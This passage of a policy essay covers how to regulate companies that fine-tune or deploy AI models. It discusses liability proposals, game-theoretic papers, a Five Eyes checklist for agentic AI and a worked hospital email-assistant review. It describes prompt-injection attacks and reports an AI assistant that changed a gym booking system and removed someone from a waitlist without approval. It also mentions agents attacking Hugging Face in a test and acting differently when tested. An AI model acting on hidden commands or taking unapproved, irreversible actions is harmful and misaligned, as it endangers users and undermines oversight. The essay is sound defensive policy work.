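Williams and colleagues therefore combine several criteria. A company would come under the rules only if the original model was already regulated and the company either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe its change created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the developer, a large gain in abilities relevant to dangerous fields, or heavy use of computing. They suggest the computing threshold might start at 10% of the level at which a model becomes regulated. With the EU's figure of $10^{25}$ operations for systemic risk, that would be $10^{24}$, about five times what a typical large fine-tune of GPT-4 would use.

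A company that met these conditions would register and then show either that its change didn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it had reduced the risk. Williams and colleagues would exempt a company if the developer had shown that the model was harmless even without its safeguards.

They recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any law on developers require them to consider how customers might modify their models. Officials would then watch for harm from modified models, and add duties for the companies that modify them only if the guidance and the rules for developers prove insufficient.

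This order makes sense for weapons and hacking, where a developer can do a lot before release. It works less well for the accountants' email assistant. The integrator that fine-tunes on old letters doesn't know it has weakened the refusals, so the condition about knowing changes wouldn't apply. The broader condition might, since published experiments now give integrators reason to expect some damage. The proposal doesn't clearly cover an assistant with too much access to client folders.

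Waiting for evidence of harm from modified models may also mean overlooking risks from unmodified ones. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models. EchoLeak, which became public later that year, would not count as such a case because nobody had altered the model's weights.

### How a weak rule for integrators can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak minimum standard that applies only to integrators can make products less safe than no standard at all.

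In the simplest version, a developer brings a product to safety level $\beta_0$ and an integrator then raises it to $\beta_1$. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. A safer product earns more revenue, of which the developer gets a share $\delta$. With the other constants set to 1, their profits are

$$U_{\text{dev}} = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{int}} = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

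Suppose the two companies split the revenue evenly. The integrator adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The developer moves first and expects this, and it also provides 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires integrators to reach 0.49, slightly less than they already reach. The developer can leave all the work to the integrator, which still makes a profit of about 0.005 and so complies instead of giving up the product. The product ends up at 0.49, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245. Without the rule, if the developer had provided nothing, the integrator would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

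The fall can be larger than 0.01. Under these formulas, when the two companies split the revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the final safety level, and a minimum just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever the companies share the revenue and costs follow this pattern. The range of minimums that lower safety is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue.

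A minimum at or above the level that companies reach unregulated can't lower safety, but it can reduce integrators' profits. With a minimum of 1 for the integrator alone, safety doubles to 1, but the integrator's profit falls to zero while the developer's rises to about 0.41. If the government also requires the developer to reach 0.5, safety is again 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without rules. The companies couldn't reach this outcome through a promise alone, because the integrator moves last and would profit from adding less safety than it promised.

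Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect in a model with several competing integrators. The integrators bear the cost of accidents and aim for a total level of safety, so they make up the difference if the developer does less, even without a rule. A minimum below that level changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment. In the earlier model, the integrator adds a fixed amount whatever the developer does, so the developer can exploit a legal minimum. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement, and warns that very strict rules might lead companies to stop using the AI model.

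Both papers are theoretical, with no data on how real companies respond to rules. They also treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. That is reasonable for resistance to hidden commands, which a developer can train into a model and an integrator can add with filters. It doesn't fit folder access, because only the integrator or its customer controls which folders an assistant can open, so the developer has no work there to cut back. The risk of backfiring is therefore a reason to keep duties on developers and to set standards for integrators above present practice, but not to leave integrators alone.

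### A checklist from five countries' security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) already covers much of what an examiner would need to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the NSA and other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

The guidance is for organisations that build, buy or run agents, and following it is voluntary. A government could turn its main recommendations into things that a company has to demonstrate:

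| Subject | What the company would show |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent has its own identity and only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it |
| Tools | The agent can use only an approved list of tools and versions |
| Human approval | People decide in advance which actions need approval, and high-impact actions always do |
| Rollout | The agent starts with little access and independence and gets more only after evaluation |
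| Logs | Records cover the agent's tool use, decisions and changes of privilege, and the agent can't alter them |
| Uncertainty | The agent stops and asks a person when it is unsure |
| Reversal | Staff can return to an earlier version that worked |
| Responsibility | The organisation has settled who is accountable and who owns the risk |

The agencies give examples of permissions that are too broad, including a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe a procurement agent with wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent could alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs would look normal because the trusted agent carried out each step.

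An examiner using the checklist would have caught the dangerous combination of permissions behind EchoLeak only by looking at them together, since each might seem justified by itself. For this reason, the agencies recommend studying the whole system. They name an established safety engineering method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, that looks for accidents caused by interactions between working parts.

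### The parts of a review

A review needs a *trigger*, a rule for deciding which products it covers. The trigger could depend on what a system can do and where it is used. A reasonable first version would cover AI systems in fields such as health care and finance that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. It could also cover systems that take irreversible actions. The review requirement would begin when an organisation switched the system on, whether it had bought the system or built it for its own staff.

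The company would then submit a *file on the configuration*, listing the model and its version, any fine-tuning, the standing instructions, tools, permissions, data sources, points of human approval, and the people responsible. EU food law provides a precedent by requiring a food business to know who supplied a product and who bought it, so that officials can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest similar records for modified models, so that a regulator could trace a major incident back to the original model.

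The *test in the setting* would use the actual tools and realistic messages, first in an isolated copy of the system and then with a limited number of real users. An outside tester should run at least part of it. The agencies recommend varying the agent's tools, its independence and the presence of other agents, and sampling several answers to each prompt. They warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. Examiners would therefore also need records from ordinary use.

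A successful review would end with an *approved range of changes*, which reviewers would sort by risk, as medicines regulators already do. An integrator could reword a greeting without asking and replace the model after passing agreed tests, but would need a full review before connecting a new source of private data. Reviewers should specify the effects that matter in this range, such as who can receive a message, because restoring a single sentence can change a system's behaviour a great deal.

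*Incident reports* would show the authority when the approved limits weren't working. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August in which an Australian's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had approved neither action. Nobody was hurt, and a gym might never report such an incident, but the same behaviour on a hospital's waiting list would be serious. Companies should report serious failures promptly and regularly send counts of blocked actions, which can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

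The authority would also need the *power to suspend* a product or restrict it to a safer mode. A suspension or restriction order works only if the company can carry it out. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the possible safeguards, along with live monitoring and alerts. The company should also have people who can take over the work; otherwise it will have a strong reason to resist suspension.

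### A hospital assistant that answers patients' emails

Suppose a small integrator sells a hospital an assistant that runs on a rented model, reads patient records and incoming emails, and sends replies. The assistant would meet the trigger immediately.

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the assistant shouldn't be running, and an examiner could reasonably refuse it. The examiner could also ask whether a narrower version would be acceptable.

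The file might show that the assistant uses one account that can open every patient's record. A command hidden in one patient's email could then make the assistant send out another patient's letters. The integrator can fix this outside the model with an ordinary program that matches each email's sender to a patient and gives the assistant temporary access to only that patient's record. The program also locks the reply address, so the model can't send the answer anywhere else. An attacker who writes from their own address could then obtain only their own data.

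This arrangement still fails if someone forges an email address or gets into a patient's mailbox, as an abusive partner might. For anything clinical, the reply could ask the patient to log in to the hospital's website. The integrator should also remove web browsing and block links and images that the assistant creates, because data can leak through their URLs.

The agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For this assistant, the result might look like this:

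| Action | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a patient's own appointment | Usually a correction is enough | The assistant acts alone |
| Move that appointment at the patient's request | Yes, if the hospital holds the old slot for a day | The assistant acts alone |
| Change another patient's place on a waiting list | Not reliably | The software doesn't allow it |
| Send test results or advice on medicines | No | A clinician approves the message |
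| Answer a message that may describe an emergency | No | The assistant stops and alerts staff |

This rule needs the most testing because recognising an emergency depends on the model's judgement. Patients may describe a stroke as "feeling funny". The hospital could reduce the risk by having staff skim all new messages within an hour, though the assistant would then save less time.

Testing would begin with staff approving every reply. If the department receives 400 emails a day and wants to show that fewer than one reply in 1,000 discloses something about the wrong patient, it needs about 3,000 drafts in a row without that mistake, which would take eight days. At one minute per draft, staff would spend almost seven hours a day on approvals. The hospital could then let the assistant send appointment messages without approval and still require it for clinical ones.

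Approval by a person is weaker than it looks, because people who see hundreds of good drafts stop reading carefully. The examiner can measure this by planting mistakes in some drafts. If staff approve five of 20 wrong drafts, they are catching only about three-quarters of errors, and the hospital should reduce their workload or redesign the screen.

Outside testers would also send the assistant hostile emails. Some might resemble the phishing messages the agencies mention, which hide commands telling an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Others might ask the assistant to copy a letter to a new address or claim to come from the hospital's own IT staff. If the integrator had fine-tuned the model on old hospital correspondence, the testers would need to use prompts resembling those letters to check whether the training had weakened the model's refusals or led to misaligned answers.

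The approved range might allow new clinic hours, clearer wording and any model version that passed the same tests. Connecting laboratory results, allowing replies to outside doctors or removing a clinician's approval would require another review. The hospital would report every message that disclosed another patient's information. After two such messages in a month, or any gap in the logs, the assistant would automatically go back to only writing drafts. The integrator and hospital would need to agree in advance who could allow it to send messages again.

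### Objections to reviewing integrators

The most obvious difficulty is that there are too many organisations and models for any authority to examine them all. About 18,000 organisations use Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues point to more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified copies.

A narrow trigger makes the task much smaller. If it applied to one in 50 of the 18,000 organisations, there would be 360 reviews, costing £9 million before staff time at the British rate of £25,000 each. One in 50 is an assumption, and a trigger that included every email assistant in health and finance might apply to far more. Hospitals that used the same configuration could share most of one review, with a shorter check of local permissions. The supply of competent examiners is harder to increase. Williams and colleagues warn that the quality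 of safety work may fall as more companies have to do it and too few experts are available to check it.

Model updates create a different problem, because a product may not send enough messages between updates to show that each version is safe. Integrators can instead test each version overnight on a fixed set of simulated messages, and developers could give notice of updates and keep the old version available during testing. The best protection is to put important limits outside the model. If an ordinary program decides which record the assistant can open, an update to the model doesn't change that limit. This works less well for advice and emergency messages, where the model's own judgement matters.

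Companies will also object to handing over trade secrets, since an integrator's instructions and scaffolding may be most of what it has to sell. But British reviewers already see such material under confidentiality agreements, and American aviation officials protect the designs of companies that alter aircraft. The public notice could list only the product's name, the model it uses, its permitted uses and the date of review. Examiners can check a hospital's permissions without the developer's weights or training data, but they need the developer's test results and known limitations, which small integrators can rarely obtain by themselves. Legally requiring developers to share this information would help more than requiring integrators to ask for it.

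The objection that review would burden small companies is harder to answer. According to Williams and colleagues, the cost of regulation often falls most heavily on smaller companies, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a developer could also profit from a rule that hurts integrators. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a company with three employees can leak as many patient records as a large one. Governments could instead publish test messages, pay part of the cost and let integrators reuse the developer's evidence. Some useful products would probably still disappear, especially those with few customers. That loss is easier to justify for products that handle patient records than for those that draft marketing copy, so the trigger for review should exclude marketing tools.

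A review that begins when a product goes on sale would miss systems that companies build for themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an internal test, and China's registration rules exempt assistants that only an organisation's own staff use. If the duty began when a system was switched on, it would cover a hospital's in-house assistant. It would cover a developer's experiments only if the law said so, and reviewing every experiment would be unreasonable. Goemans and colleagues discuss *entity governance*, meaning rules for the organisation as a whole rather than for one model or product. For a laboratory running thousands of agents, such rules could require checks on isolation, monitoring and the authority to stop a run. A regulator would still depend on companies to disclose their internal systems, so it would need a way to inspect them, and employees who report problems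 would need protection.

Finally, some dangerous abilities will show up only in tests of the model itself. A hospital examiner lacks the classified knowledge and the equipment to measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and would have to rely on earlier tests, as the reviewer of an altered aircraft relies on the original certificate. An integrator whose scaffolding greatly raised a model's hacking ability would need to go back to the specialists who tested the model.

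The two kinds of review could still compete for the same scarce staff. A government with enough staff for only one should probably keep testing models for catastrophic abilities, because a single failure there could do far more damage than a product error such as a misdirected email. Health and financial regulators already employ people who understand hospitals and banks, so they could take on much of the product review without drawing on the staff who test models.
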